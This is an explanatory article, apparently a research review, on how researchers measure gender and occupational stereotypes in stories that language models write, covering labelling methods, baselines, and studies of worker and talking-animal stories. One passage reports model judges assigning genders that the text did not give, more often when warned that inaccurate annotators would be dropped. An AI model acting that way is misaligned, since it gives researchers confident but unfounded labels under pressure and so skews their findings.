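# Measuring gender and role stereotypes in text generated by language models

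## What is counted, and how gender is read from a text

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write by predicting the likely next word. To study gender stereotypes in these models, researchers ask a model for many stories, biographies or dialogues, record the gender of the people in them, and compare the totals with an outside standard. This work grew out of tests of older software. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, cites a 2016 example in which a program completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

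Many later tests used fixed sentences in which a model had to interpret a pronoun or pick a candidate. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, prefer free storytelling because a rigid test may reveal its purpose and a model could adapt to it. People also use models to write stories. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, mention parents who read their children picture books made by Google's Gemini Storybook.

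Suppose a model receives a request for a very short story about an engineer, and returns this (invented) text:

> The engineer reached the dam before dawn. Her assistant, Daniel, had already read the gauges, and he was frightened. She checked his figures twice, told him gently to go home, and opened the spillway by hand. By noon the valley was safe.

The protagonist is a woman whose occupation came from the request. A reader has to infer her traits, such as that she is careful because she checks figures twice, and gentle because of how she speaks. Her actions are the verbs (reached, checked, told, opened). In the plot, she saves the valley, while Daniel is frightened and goes home. A researcher could record all of this and still learn almost nothing about the model from a single story. The researcher would learn more from five hundred stories if a man opened the spillway in 480 of them, or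 if the women always spoke gently and the men never did.

### Three questions

To measure which genders appear in generated text, researchers use a gender-unstated prompt, a request that leaves the character's gender open, so the model must either assign a gender or leave it unspecified. They then calculate the gender share, the percentage of protagonists labelled female, male, neutral or unmarked.

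To study how a model describes women and men, researchers usually specify the gender in the request (a gender-stated prompt) and keep everything else the same, so that any difference between the two sets of texts is associated with gender. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used prompts with and without a stated gender on the same list of fictional workers. Using both is worthwhile because a model could make half of its engineers women and still describe every one of those women as gentle.

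Eloundou and colleagues studied whether the user's identity changes the text. They call this first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person typing rather than to the people a system ranks or judges. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so they could send it the same opening message under different names and compare the replies. One pattern they had in mind was a story whose hero shares the user's gender. A model with this pattern might write about a female engineer for Mary and a male one for John. Its overall gender share would be even, and a study that never varied the user would miss the pattern.

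### Four ways to read gender

Each question depends on a gender label for every story. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) point out that generated images have no real person behind them, so a label can't get anyone's identity wrong. It can only describe perceived gender, the gender an observer infers from the cues. The same is true of an engineer in a story. Dong and Wang separate a label's validity (whether it measures what it should) from its legitimacy (whether anyone should assign it). They have a reservation about legitimacy even for invented people, because sorting them by surface cues still reinforces the habit of sorting real people that way.

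The simplest method is to count pronouns. The engineer story has two feminine pronouns, "her" and "she", and three masculine ones, "he", "his" and "him", so a bare count would label the engineer a man, even though all three masculine pronouns refer to Daniel. First-person narrators cause a different problem, because "I" has no gender in English. Gadhia and colleagues rejected pronoun counts after finding that 15.9% of their gender-stated narratives used the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

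Coreference resolution software, which works out which words in a text refer to the same character, addresses the problem with Daniel. It should link "her" and "she" to the engineer and the other three pronouns to the assistant. Finkley and colleagues, who study talking animals, also needed it to tell animals from objects. In a story with a bear and a jar of honey, "it" may refer to either, and a careless count would treat an "it" that means the jar as evidence that the bear is gender-neutral.

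The software does much worse with characters who are neither "he" nor "she". *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) tested several systems on sentences that mention two people, such as one in which a counselor informs a patient that "their qualifications were in psychology". Two leading systems, LingMess and CAW-coref, did well with "he" and "she", scored close to chance (50%) with singular "they", and scored far below chance with "xe", a newer pronoun that some non-binary people use. These sentences are deliberately hard, and an ordinary story offers more clues. But the errors mainly affect characters called "they" or "xe", so a count that relies on this software may miss non-binary protagonists that the model wrote.

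The third method uses names. Chen and colleagues chose it to handle stories with second characters or first-person narrators. Their prompt asked for the main character's full name, and a software package then scored each name by gender. They discarded names as neutral only if they scored between 0.49 and 0.51, a band so narrow that most names shared by women and men would still be classified as female or male.

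A name list assigns the same gender to every character called Alex, the standard example of an ambiguous name. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT wrote 40 character descriptions for each gender specification and used the name Alex for 11 non-binary characters, six men, and some characters who had no pronouns. The gender a name indicates can also depend on the language. Dong and Wang note that Juan is a man's name in Spanish, but a Chinese character common in women's names is spelled the same way in Latin letters. Name lists also can't classify unnamed characters, such as the engineer in the dam story, where the only name is Daniel. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews such problems of validity and ethics more generally.

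The last method is to hand the text to a model judge, a language model that does the labelling in place of a human reader. Gadhia and colleagues gave each narrative to a model called Flan-T5-XL and asked for the subject's gender. They did not simply take its written reply. They looked up the log-probability that the model attached to the beginning of each permitted answer, "male", "female" or "none". With m, f and n for these three numbers, the weight of the label "female" is

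P(female) = eᶠ / (eᵐ + eᶠ + eⁿ)

and the label with the greatest weight wins. If m were −1.5, f −0.5 and n −3, the weights would be about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, and the narrative would count as female. This works without pronouns, and it can use titles, names and anything else in the text.

A model judge can also assign a gender that the text does not give. If "Her assistant" becomes "An assistant" and "She" becomes "The engineer", the text has no clue to the engineer's gender, and the right label is "none". *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports a similar test, run in October 2026. In a typical text, a named person joins a community choir and practises every evening. The instructions told the model to answer that it could not tell whenever the text left something open. GPT-5.6 Luna still assigned a gender based on the person's name in 32.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 13.7%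 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 6.6%. When the instructions added that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, Luna's figure rose to about half.

Those texts contained names from which gender could be guessed. A judge may also guess gender from an occupation, which would be a worse problem for a study of occupations. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite passages in a new style. Where a passage gave no gender, the models often added one, and it followed the stereotype, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. This evidence is indirect because the models were rewriting text, not labelling gender. But a judge with the same tendency would label engineers of unstated gender as men and nurses of unstated gender as women, and the study would then attribute the judge's stereotype to the stories.

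### Why one story is never enough

A model given the same request twice may write about a male engineer the first time and a female engineer the second. At each step the model gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of one), a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses these to draw a token at random. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a John and a Mary who send a chatbot the same query. The chatbot may suggest nursing to either of them on one run and medicine on the next, so only the distribution of responses over many runs can show a bias.

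Chen and colleagues collected 75 stories per occupation from each model, each in a fresh session so that no story could influence another. If a model's true share of women in a job is 50%, the share in a sample of 75 will fall between roughly 39% and 61% nineteen times out of twenty. This is precise enough to distinguish a female-dominated job from a male-dominated one, but not to reliably distinguish 50% from 55%.

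Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If a token has score z and the temperature is τ, its probability is proportional to exp(z/τ). Suppose that at temperature 1 a model is three times as likely to write "he" as "she" at the point that determines the protagonist's gender, so that 75% of protagonists are male. At 0.5 the odds are squared, to 9 to 1, and the male share is 90%. At 0.2, the lowest setting that Gadhia and colleagues used, the odds are 243 to 1 and the male share is 99.6%. Because the same model can produce such different results, a gender share is hard to interpret without its temperature.

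Finkley and colleagues found that temperature made little difference to their six models, but they mostly compared 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25. By the same arithmetic, the male share falls only from 81% to 71% over that range, and in a real story the hero's gender depends on many draws, not one. Chen and colleagues left every model at its default temperature, because that is what most users get.

### Pretraining and post-training

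The scores come from training, which has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. The developer trains it on example requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), adjusts it towards answers that people or other models rate higher, and may also reward it on tasks where a program can check the result. Eloundou and colleagues call it a common misconception that chatbots have only learned to predict the next word.

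The difference matters for stereotypes because a model may learn to associate engineers with men from its pretraining text, and post-training may then weaken the association, hide it or overcorrect for it. To tell which happened, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. Most commercial developers keep theirs private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo 3 models, which is why Gadhia and colleagues chose OLMo 3. Their comparison is still imperfect because the prompts differed between stages. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they gave it the opening of a first-person narrative to continue, and they gave the later checkpoints an ordinary request.

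Chen and colleagues worked mostly with commercial models and compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy post-training. These models also differ in size, age and training text, so a gap between them can suggest, but not prove, that post-training is the cause.

### What to compare the numbers with

Researchers judge a model's output by comparing it with a set of figures called the reference distribution, and they use several different ones. If half of the engineers in a model's text are women, the choice of reference distribution determines whether that counts as a stereotype, a correction or a distortion.

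Labour statistics are the obvious baseline for comparison. Gadhia and colleagues used the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures for the share of women in each occupation. The figures cover only one country, and their categories are coarse, so the researchers had to match "scientist" with everyone in the life, physical and social sciences. The more serious objection is that few people think fiction should reproduce the present division of labour, which is itself part of what critics of stereotypes complain about.

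Stereotype ratings record what people believe about jobs. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a 2003 study whose participants rated occupations from 1 (female) to 7 (male). They converted each rating to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a 5.5 becomes 75% male. The ratings are useful for diagnosis, though nobody proposes them as a goal. If a model's output is closer to the ratings than to the labour figures, it resembles popular belief more than actual employment.

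Stories written by people show how human authors respond to the same request. Finkley and colleagues had 1,327 such stories from readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who completed an almost identical opening about an animal. The animal was masculine in 39.9% of the stories and feminine in 13.4%. A model that matched these proportions would reproduce a human bias, measured only among one magazine's volunteers.

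Researchers can also compare the output with the model's own training text, or with an even split. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, reviewed the same choices in research on software that tags photographs, and found that each rests on an assumption. Comparing output with training data assumes that a system should not widen differences already in that data. An even split was the usual standard for the training images themselves, on the theory that systems perform worse for groups that rarely appear in their training data. That reason does not apply to fiction, where choosing an even split reflects a view about what imagined worlds should look like, which may be a good view but cannot be established by any dataset.

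Some studies avoid part of the problem by using the occupational ranking, which orders jobs from most female to most male in a model's texts, regardless of the overall gender share. The share of women could rise in every occupation without changing this order.

### Harm without a decision

Katzman and colleagues use an established distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm deprives people of opportunities or resources, as when a lender unfairly refuses a loan. Making an invented engineer a man does not cause this kind of harm, since no real engineer loses a job as a result. Representational harm affects what people believe about a group and so the group's standing in society. It falls on all the group's members, including those who never use the system.

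*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines the kinds of representational harm more precisely. Stereotyping presents the members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treats some characteristic as a mark of true membership. Stereotypes can be flattering, so a story with gentle heroines can still stereotype women. Erasure ignores socially important differences between groups, or fails to recognise that a group exists. Finkley and colleagues use "erasure" for stories in which female characters hardly appear.

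The definitions fit single utterances better than collections of stories. The story of the dam makes no claim about women in general, and neither would any single story with a male engineer. Anything objectionable is in the proportions across many stories, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework applies to particular outputs and would need some adapting for distributions. They also insist on separating a system's behaviour from its effects on the world, and counting protagonists measures behaviour. Experiments with readers would be needed to find out whether children who read a hundred such stories come to think differently about engineers. Finkley and colleagues argue strongly that the missing heroines matter, but they leave that question to future work.

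## Stories about workers: more women, but the same ranking of jobs

Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (March 2024) found that about two thirds of the protagonists in ordinary short stories by ChatGPT were women.

Spillner asked GPT-3.5, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, to write about a day in the life of a person in each of 66 professions. People associate half of these professions with women and half with men, so a model that copied popular stereotypes should have written about similar numbers of women and men. A model that ignored gender should have done the same. In a sample of 27 stories per profession, Spillner found 1,171 women, 609 men, and two computer programmers whose gender was unstated or non-binary.

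The extra women were concentrated in certain jobs. In the professions that people associate with women, almost every protagonist was a woman, and most of these professions had no men at all. The professions that people associate with men split roughly by status. Bartenders, butchers and carpenters were men even more often than the stereotype ratings suggest. Pilots, professors and chefs were women in about half of the stories. Lawyers, dentists and astronauts were women in at least 80% of stories, and doctors in 97%.

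Spillner inferred the protagonist's gender by counting "she", "he" and "they", which worked because nearly all the stories had one named character, introduced at the start. "They" was the most common pronoun in 31 stories. Spillner read all 31 and found that in 29 of them this was only because the protagonist was working with somebody else. In a random sample of 90 stories, the counts matched a human reading every time. The study tested only one model with essentially one prompt.

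### Ten models and 106 occupations

A year later, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested six fairly small models in *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*. By August 2025 they had extended the study to ten models and 106 occupations and renamed it *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. The models included some from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families, which all date from 2024, so the results may not hold for later generations.

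Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, for a total of 7,950. The prompt was the same each time except for the main character's occupation. It asked for "a story opening and setting" with the character's full name, and gave no other details.

Asking for a name avoids the problems that second characters and first-person narrators cause when gender is inferred from pronouns. But most first names suggest a gender, and a model that might otherwise have left a nurse's gender open has to pick a name, so this design provides very little evidence about gender-neutral protagonists.

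To check the software that assigned genders to names, Chen and colleagues labelled 3,000 stories by hand. The software's labels matched theirs in 98.77% of the stories, which leaves about 37 mistakes. Even if all 37 had been in the same direction, they would have changed the overall gender share by little more than one percentage point.

A bigger risk is that language models often reuse the same names. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elara hardly occurs in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels. A name list that assigns Elara the wrong gender could mislabel a large block of stories.

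Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured how often first names repeat in stories across 20 models and four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. The most common names also differed from model to model. Three thousand hand-labelled stories therefore test far fewer than three thousand different names, and an accuracy of 98.77% for one group of models does not guarantee the same accuracy for a newer model with different common names.

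### Measuring the level and the order

Chen and colleagues summarised each model with two numbers. The averaged male proportion deviation measures whether the model writes more or fewer men than a reference distribution. For each occupation i, let mᵢ be the male share in the model's stories and rᵢ the male share in the reference. With n occupations,

averaged male proportion deviation = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − rᵢ)

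A negative result means the model writes more women than the reference contains. The differences keep their signs, so a surplus of men in one job can cancel a surplus of women in another.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings and ignores the level. Take every possible pair of occupations. A pair is concordant if the model and the reference agree on which of the two jobs is more male, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

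τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs, 5,565 for 106 occupations. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If some jobs tie, for example because a model makes every hairdresser and secretary a woman, statisticians usually adjust the denominator.

Here is an invented example with three jobs:

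| Job | Reference, male | Model A, male | Model B, male | Model C, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdresser | 10% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Pharmacist | 50% | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| Roofer | 90% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Average deviation | | −25 points | −25 points | 0 points |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Model A is 10, 35 and 30 points below the reference, an average deviation of −25 points. Its stories have a much larger share of women than the reference, but all three pairs of jobs are in the same order, so tau is 1. Judged by ranking alone, the model fully preserves the reference's stereotypes.

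Model B has the same three percentages, but those for hairdressers and pharmacists are swapped. Its average deviation is still −25 points. One of the three pairs is now discordant, so tau falls to (2 − 1)/3.

Neither the average deviation nor the ranking measures whether a model exaggerates the differences between jobs. Model C has an average deviation of zero and a perfect ranking, but its stories include no men in a job where one worker in ten is a man, and no women in a job where one worker in ten is a woman.

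### More women, in a familiar order

Across the ten models, women were at least 80% of the protagonists in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only five. With the original six models, women reached that share in 58 of 100 occupations and men in the same five, so the size of the imbalance depends considerably on which models are included.

In the first version of the study, the median share of men across the 100 occupations was 47.3% in the US labour figures and 56.5% in the stereotype ratings. It was below 20% for all six models, and below 10% for some. The models therefore overrepresent women relative to both references, and by much more than the references differ from each other.

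The rankings look quite different. These are the values of tau for the six original models:

| Model | Tau with US labour statistics | Tau with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.55 | 0.63 |

If no jobs tie, a tau of 0.70 means that the model and the reference put 85% of pairs of jobs in the same order. All six models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the labour figures, and Chen and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the larger study.

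That conclusion is plausible, but the gap between the two columns is small, at two to five pairs in every hundred. The very small p-values in the study show that each tau is above zero, but not that one tau is higher than the other. Matching jobs to the broad categories in the labour figures also makes each job's figure slightly wrong, and this noise weakens only the agreement with the labour statistics. The consistency across all six models is some reassurance, though four of them come from Google and may share much of their training.

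The ranking of jobs is also only roughly the same. A tau of 0.63 means that nearly one pair of jobs in five is in the wrong order. Some of the disagreement probably comes from professional jobs, because the models made lawyers and programmers mostly women, while the references put these jobs near the middle or slightly on the male side. Similarly, people rate doctors as more likely to be men, but doctors in Spillner's stories were women far more often than cashiers or teachers are in any labour survey. The rankings agree best at the two ends of the list, where secretaries are women and car mechanics are men.

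### One gender per job

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, examined the exaggeration that the average deviation and tau both miss. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, except for DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000. Every profile had a field for gender, so the team did not need to infer it from a name.

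The models mostly gave each job one gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles and Gemini for 89%. The real workforce is much more mixed. A model whose profiles are 60% women overall may therefore have many jobs done only by women and fewer done only by men, with hardly any occupations that are 60% female.

The majority gender in a model's stories about a job usually matched the majority gender in the real job. The two differed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those 27 the stories had mostly women in a job where most workers are men. The clearest case is chefs, who are 23% women in the United States but were mostly women in all four models' stories. Workers in manual jobs, such as truck drivers, electricians and construction workers, were still mostly men. The four models,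 each from a different company, divided jobs between women and men much as Spillner found GPT-3.5 did.

Whether the models over-represent women in these data depends on how the results are summarized. Averaged over the occupations, women were modestly over-represented. van der Linden and colleagues also fitted a curve relating each job's share of women in the profiles to its share in the workforce. At the median occupation, which is about 36% female, the curve put the models together 6.1 points below the workforce share. Individually, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral were 7 to 11 points above it at that point, and Gemini was 7.6 points below. Yet Gemini made 85% of software developers women, against 20% in the workforce, and reversed more occupations than any other model. The average gives full weight to a few very large reversals like this one, while the curve's value at the median describes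 only the middle of the range. Both summaries are correct, so a claim that a model "over-represents women" is incomplete without the summary it is based on.

### Does post-training explain the surplus?

Spillner suspects that the developers overcorrected, as do Chen and colleagues. People who rate a model's answers during post-training may reward the ones that avoid the stereotype of the male doctor, and the model ends up making nearly all doctors women. Spillner adds that this could explain the split by status, because raters watching for sexism may think of stock examples like doctors and lawyers but never of butchers. Spillner offers this only as a hypothesis, and also suggests that the model may have copied a trend in short stories published online.

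Chen and colleagues tested the idea by giving the task to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that did not go through modern post-training. Its protagonists were 82.0% male, which differs sharply from the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as the overcorrection account predicts.

But GPT-2 XL is also very small by 2024 standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and its training text is at least five years older. If writers put more women in professional roles during those years, or if a larger model picks up more of the variety in its training text, the male share could fall even if post-training had no effect.

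A better test compares a base model with post-trained versions of itself. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, did this for 220 occupations with OLMo 7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They collected over three million short responses and kept only those whose gendered words all pointed to one gender. In most occupations, the share of women in the base model's responses was lower than in US labour figures. A version with supervised fine-tuning was closer to those figures. In the final version, also trained on preferences between pairs of answers, the share of women was higher than in the labour figures for most occupations, but jobs associated with men still had fewer women than other jobs.

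Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the share of women rises but the ranking of jobs stays similar. Here, model size and pretraining text stayed the same. As with OLMo 3, though, the base model and the later versions received different kinds of prompt, which could explain some of the shift.

Thaler and colleagues also looked for a cause in the preference data. Preference training takes two answers to the same question and pushes the model towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. In OLMo's data, both sets of answers mentioned men more than women, but the imbalance was smaller among the preferred answers (12.8%) than among the rejected ones (20.4%). Moving away from the rejected answers therefore pushed the model towards mentioning women more. This could explain how a model comes to write more women than any of its training data contains. Confirming it would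 require training a second model on pairs without that difference.

Gadhia and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter version of the newer OLMo 3 through each stage of training. They found that post-training raised the share of women, but that the base model already wrote a higher share of women than the labour figures for nearly all of 84 occupations. The same developer's earlier base model fell below those figures. The two models learned from different text and the two teams prompted them differently, and these differences were enough to turn a shortage of women into a surplus. This considerably weakens the comparison with GPT-2 XL, because those models also learned from different text.

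Where post-training does raise the share of women, developers may not have intended it. Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse keepers and characters named Elias through OLMo 3's training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of the 11 words that the models overuse, yet 88.3% of the stories sampled from four models contained at least one. Developers probably did not intend this overuse. A preference for female protagonists could have spread from a small set of examples in the same way, and counts of finished stories would be the same if a developer had planned it.

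## Animal stories: what happens when models avoid gender

Most protagonists in the stories about workers were women. But when Finkley and colleagues asked six models for stories about talking animals, more than half of the animals had no stated gender, and nearly all the rest were male.

Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because earlier studies of children's books had found a stronger male bias among animal characters than among human ones. In one study, girls and women became steadily more common over the twentieth century, but female animals did not. The researchers also suspected that developers had trained their models to be careful about the gender of doctors and flight attendants but had not done the same for animals such as bears.

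### The experiment

Every model received the same 28 unfinished lines, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and could add up to three sentences to each. The lines combined seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) with four places (farm, kitchen, river and store). The animal speaks as "I", so nothing in the line suggests a gender.

Each model generated 50 completions of each prompt at each temperature, or 1,400 stories per temperature. Five of the models ran at three temperatures: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1 and a small instruction-trained version of OLMo 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at only two, because its default temperature is also its maximum. The total was 23,800 stories.

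Each story got one of four labels based on the pronouns used for the animal: masculine for "he", feminine for "she", neutral for "it" or singular "they", and "animal name" if the story used no pronoun and just repeated "the pig". Finkley and colleagues often combine the neutral and "animal name" labels, because the neutral pronoun was almost always "it" and they see little difference between calling a pig "it" and calling it "the pig".

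A coreference program called FastCoref found the pronouns that referred to the animal. To check it, the researchers labelled 200 stories by hand, 50 from each category, and calculated an F1 score for each label. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the stories given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the stories deserving a label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

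The average F1 was 0.95, but feminine stories, the most important label here, had the lowest score at 0.89. Their recall was 1.00, but their precision was only 0.80. The published figures fit a sample in which 10 of the 50 stories that FastCoref labeled feminine had a neutral animal or no pronoun, and the other 150 labels were all correct. The researchers later reviewed the neutral and animal-name stories by hand, but they don't mention reviewing the feminine ones. If a fifth of the feminine labels are also wrong in the full collection, the true share of female animals is about 1.7%, not the reported 2.2%.

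### Results by model

The last column below leaves out every story in which the animal had no gender.

| Author | Neutral or animal name | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
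| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 75% |

The newer of the two OpenAI models had a masculine share 25 points higher than the older one. That difference is far too large to come from random sampling, but it rests on only 28 prompts. GPT-5.1 called birds "it" 99.3% of the time and usually avoided gender for cats as well. For each of the other five animals, more than 77% of its stories were masculine.

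Gender depended heavily on the species in the other models' stories too. Across all six models, 96.3% of birds and 81.7% of cats had no gender, while 66.6% of dogs were male. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. Just over half of all female animals were cats, and Mistral's nine female animals were all cats. Claude was the only model that wrote at least one female animal of every species.

The setting made much less difference. Finkley and colleagues included the kitchen because of its association with women, but only 1.8% of the animals in kitchen stories were female, compared with 2.8% at the river.

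### Comparison with human writers

The 1,327 human stories come from the reader survey for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an article about animal characters in children's books. To keep readers from thinking about gender, the magazine told them the survey followed up on a 1980s study of "our predictive tendencies".

These readers responded to a call on social media or by email that offered a chance to win merchandise. Among those who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 were men and 46 were non-binary. Their stories may not be typical of English speakers in general, but the male animals in them can't be the result of having more male respondents than female ones.

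The survey also collected only river stories from people. Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but they compared those river stories with the models' stories from all four places. At the river alone, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, against 13.4% of people's, a difference of a little under five times. Male animals were also less common in the models' river stories than in people's (31.6% against 39.9%), while animals with no gender were more common (65.6% against 46.7%).

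The models look less male-biased than people when measured by the share of all river stories that have a male hero, but much more biased when measured by the share of males among animals given a gender. That share is 92% in the models' river stories and 75% for people. In the roughly 300 popular picture books that The Pudding examined, "he" was about twice as common as "she", a share of 68%.

The choice of denominator can reverse the order of the models. Mistral wrote fewer male animals than any other model except OLMo 3, but it had the highest male share among animals given a gender. GPT-4o's male share was almost the same as the human writers', although it wrote about a fifth as many female animals as they did.

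The right denominator depends on the question. A parent who wants to know how often a child will meet a male or female hero should count all the stories, while a researcher who wants to know which gender a model uses more often when it assigns one should leave out the neutral stories. The same model can look careful or extremely biased depending on which percentage a study reports, so it's best to report all four categories and let readers calculate either figure.

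### Does neutrality erase female characters?

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender only appears to fix bias, because male animals remain in the stories while female ones almost disappear. They say they welcome gender-neutral language in general, but they don't think these stories use it inclusively. Singular "they" referred to a lone animal character only twice, Finkley told the University of Washington (2026), whereas about 3% of the human stories used it. Finkley and colleagues want developers to aim for a more even spread of feminine, masculine, non-binary and ambiguous characters.

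Female animals are certainly missing, but the evidence that neutrality removed them is weaker. If the models had been equally neutral at the river but had divided the animals they gendered between male and female in the same proportions as people, about 8.6% of all the animals would have been female. The extra neutrality would therefore explain the fall from 13.4% to 8.6%, and the larger fall from 8.6% to 2.8% would come from how the models assigned gender when they used it.

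This calculation assumes that neutrality replaced female and male animals equally, which may be wrong. Neutrality was most common for birds and cats, two of the few animals that lean female in picture books, so it may have replaced a disproportionate number of female animals. But it can't explain why so few dogs were female. At the river, the models were less likely than people to leave a dog's gender open, yet only 19 of their 3,400 dogs across all settings were female, compared with 12.7% of the dogs in the human survey. Neutral models also didn't write fewer female animals than the others. OLMo 3, the most neutral model, had the second-highest feminine share.

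There is also a case for neutral wording. English speakers often call an animal "it", as 17% of the human stories did, and another 26% repeated the animal's name. If a request gives no gender, a neutral answer adds nothing the user didn't ask for. Kotek and colleagues count neutral wording as intended behaviour when a passage leaves gender open, as when GPT-4o summarised a message from someone whose partner wants to go skydiving and called the writer "an individual". A wrong guess there could misgender a real person. An invented bear doesn't pose that risk, but leaving its gender open may still let each child imagine the character they like.

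In *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter (1987) recorded mothers looking at picture books with their toddlers. The mothers referred to 95% of the characters of indeterminate gender as male. The study covered only three books and is almost forty years old, and parents today may read differently. But if they still do something similar, they will refer to many of the models' gender-neutral animals as male when they read the stories to their children.

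Neutral wording can suggest a gender in descriptions of people as well. Many researchers recommend that software describe visible features, such as "short hair" or "a defined jawline", instead of guessing whether a person is a woman or a man. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested this advice with 316 physical descriptions. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. For 53% of the descriptions, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others. Most readers may therefore still take the hero of a story to be a man, even if the story has no pronouns.

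A user who wants a female bear can ask for one, but Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, thinks this solves only part of the problem. Seeing a group represented also matters for people outside it, including those who would never ask, and most users accept the default. Each user also sees only their own story, so someone who reads one about a male bear can't tell that female bears hardly ever appear. This is easier to check in published books, because anyone can go through a shelf of them and count.

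Gillespie also accepts that there is no agreed amount of diversity for developers to aim for. The even spread that Finkley and colleagues propose is not an agreed target either. Their data support a strong case against the present mixture, in which the models use "he" freely and "she" almost never, but a much weaker one against a model that calls every talking animal "it".

### Is post-training the cause?

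Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutrality to counteract known biases. Walsh, the senior author, called this a "hypothesis" in the University of Washington's statement and said that outsiders can't look inside most of these models. The large gap between two models from the same company is consistent with the idea, but those models also differ in their pretraining.

The idea is also hard to reconcile with the reason for choosing animals, which was that developers had probably not trained their models for this kind of story. Both could be true if models learned to avoid guessing the gender of people and the habit spread to animals. But some of the neutrality could come from ordinary English in the pretraining text, since the human writers left 64.2% of their birds without a gender.

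Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training makes models more reluctant to mention certain genders. When Wan and colleagues gave their rating task to 16 models, the models declined most often when asked about non-binary people, especially the instruction-trained and commercial models. However, rating a jawline is a very different task from writing about a pig. A more direct test would be to give the river line to OLMo 3's base model and see whether it already writes "it" so often, since Finkley and colleagues tested only the finished version.

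### Singular "they" and neopronouns

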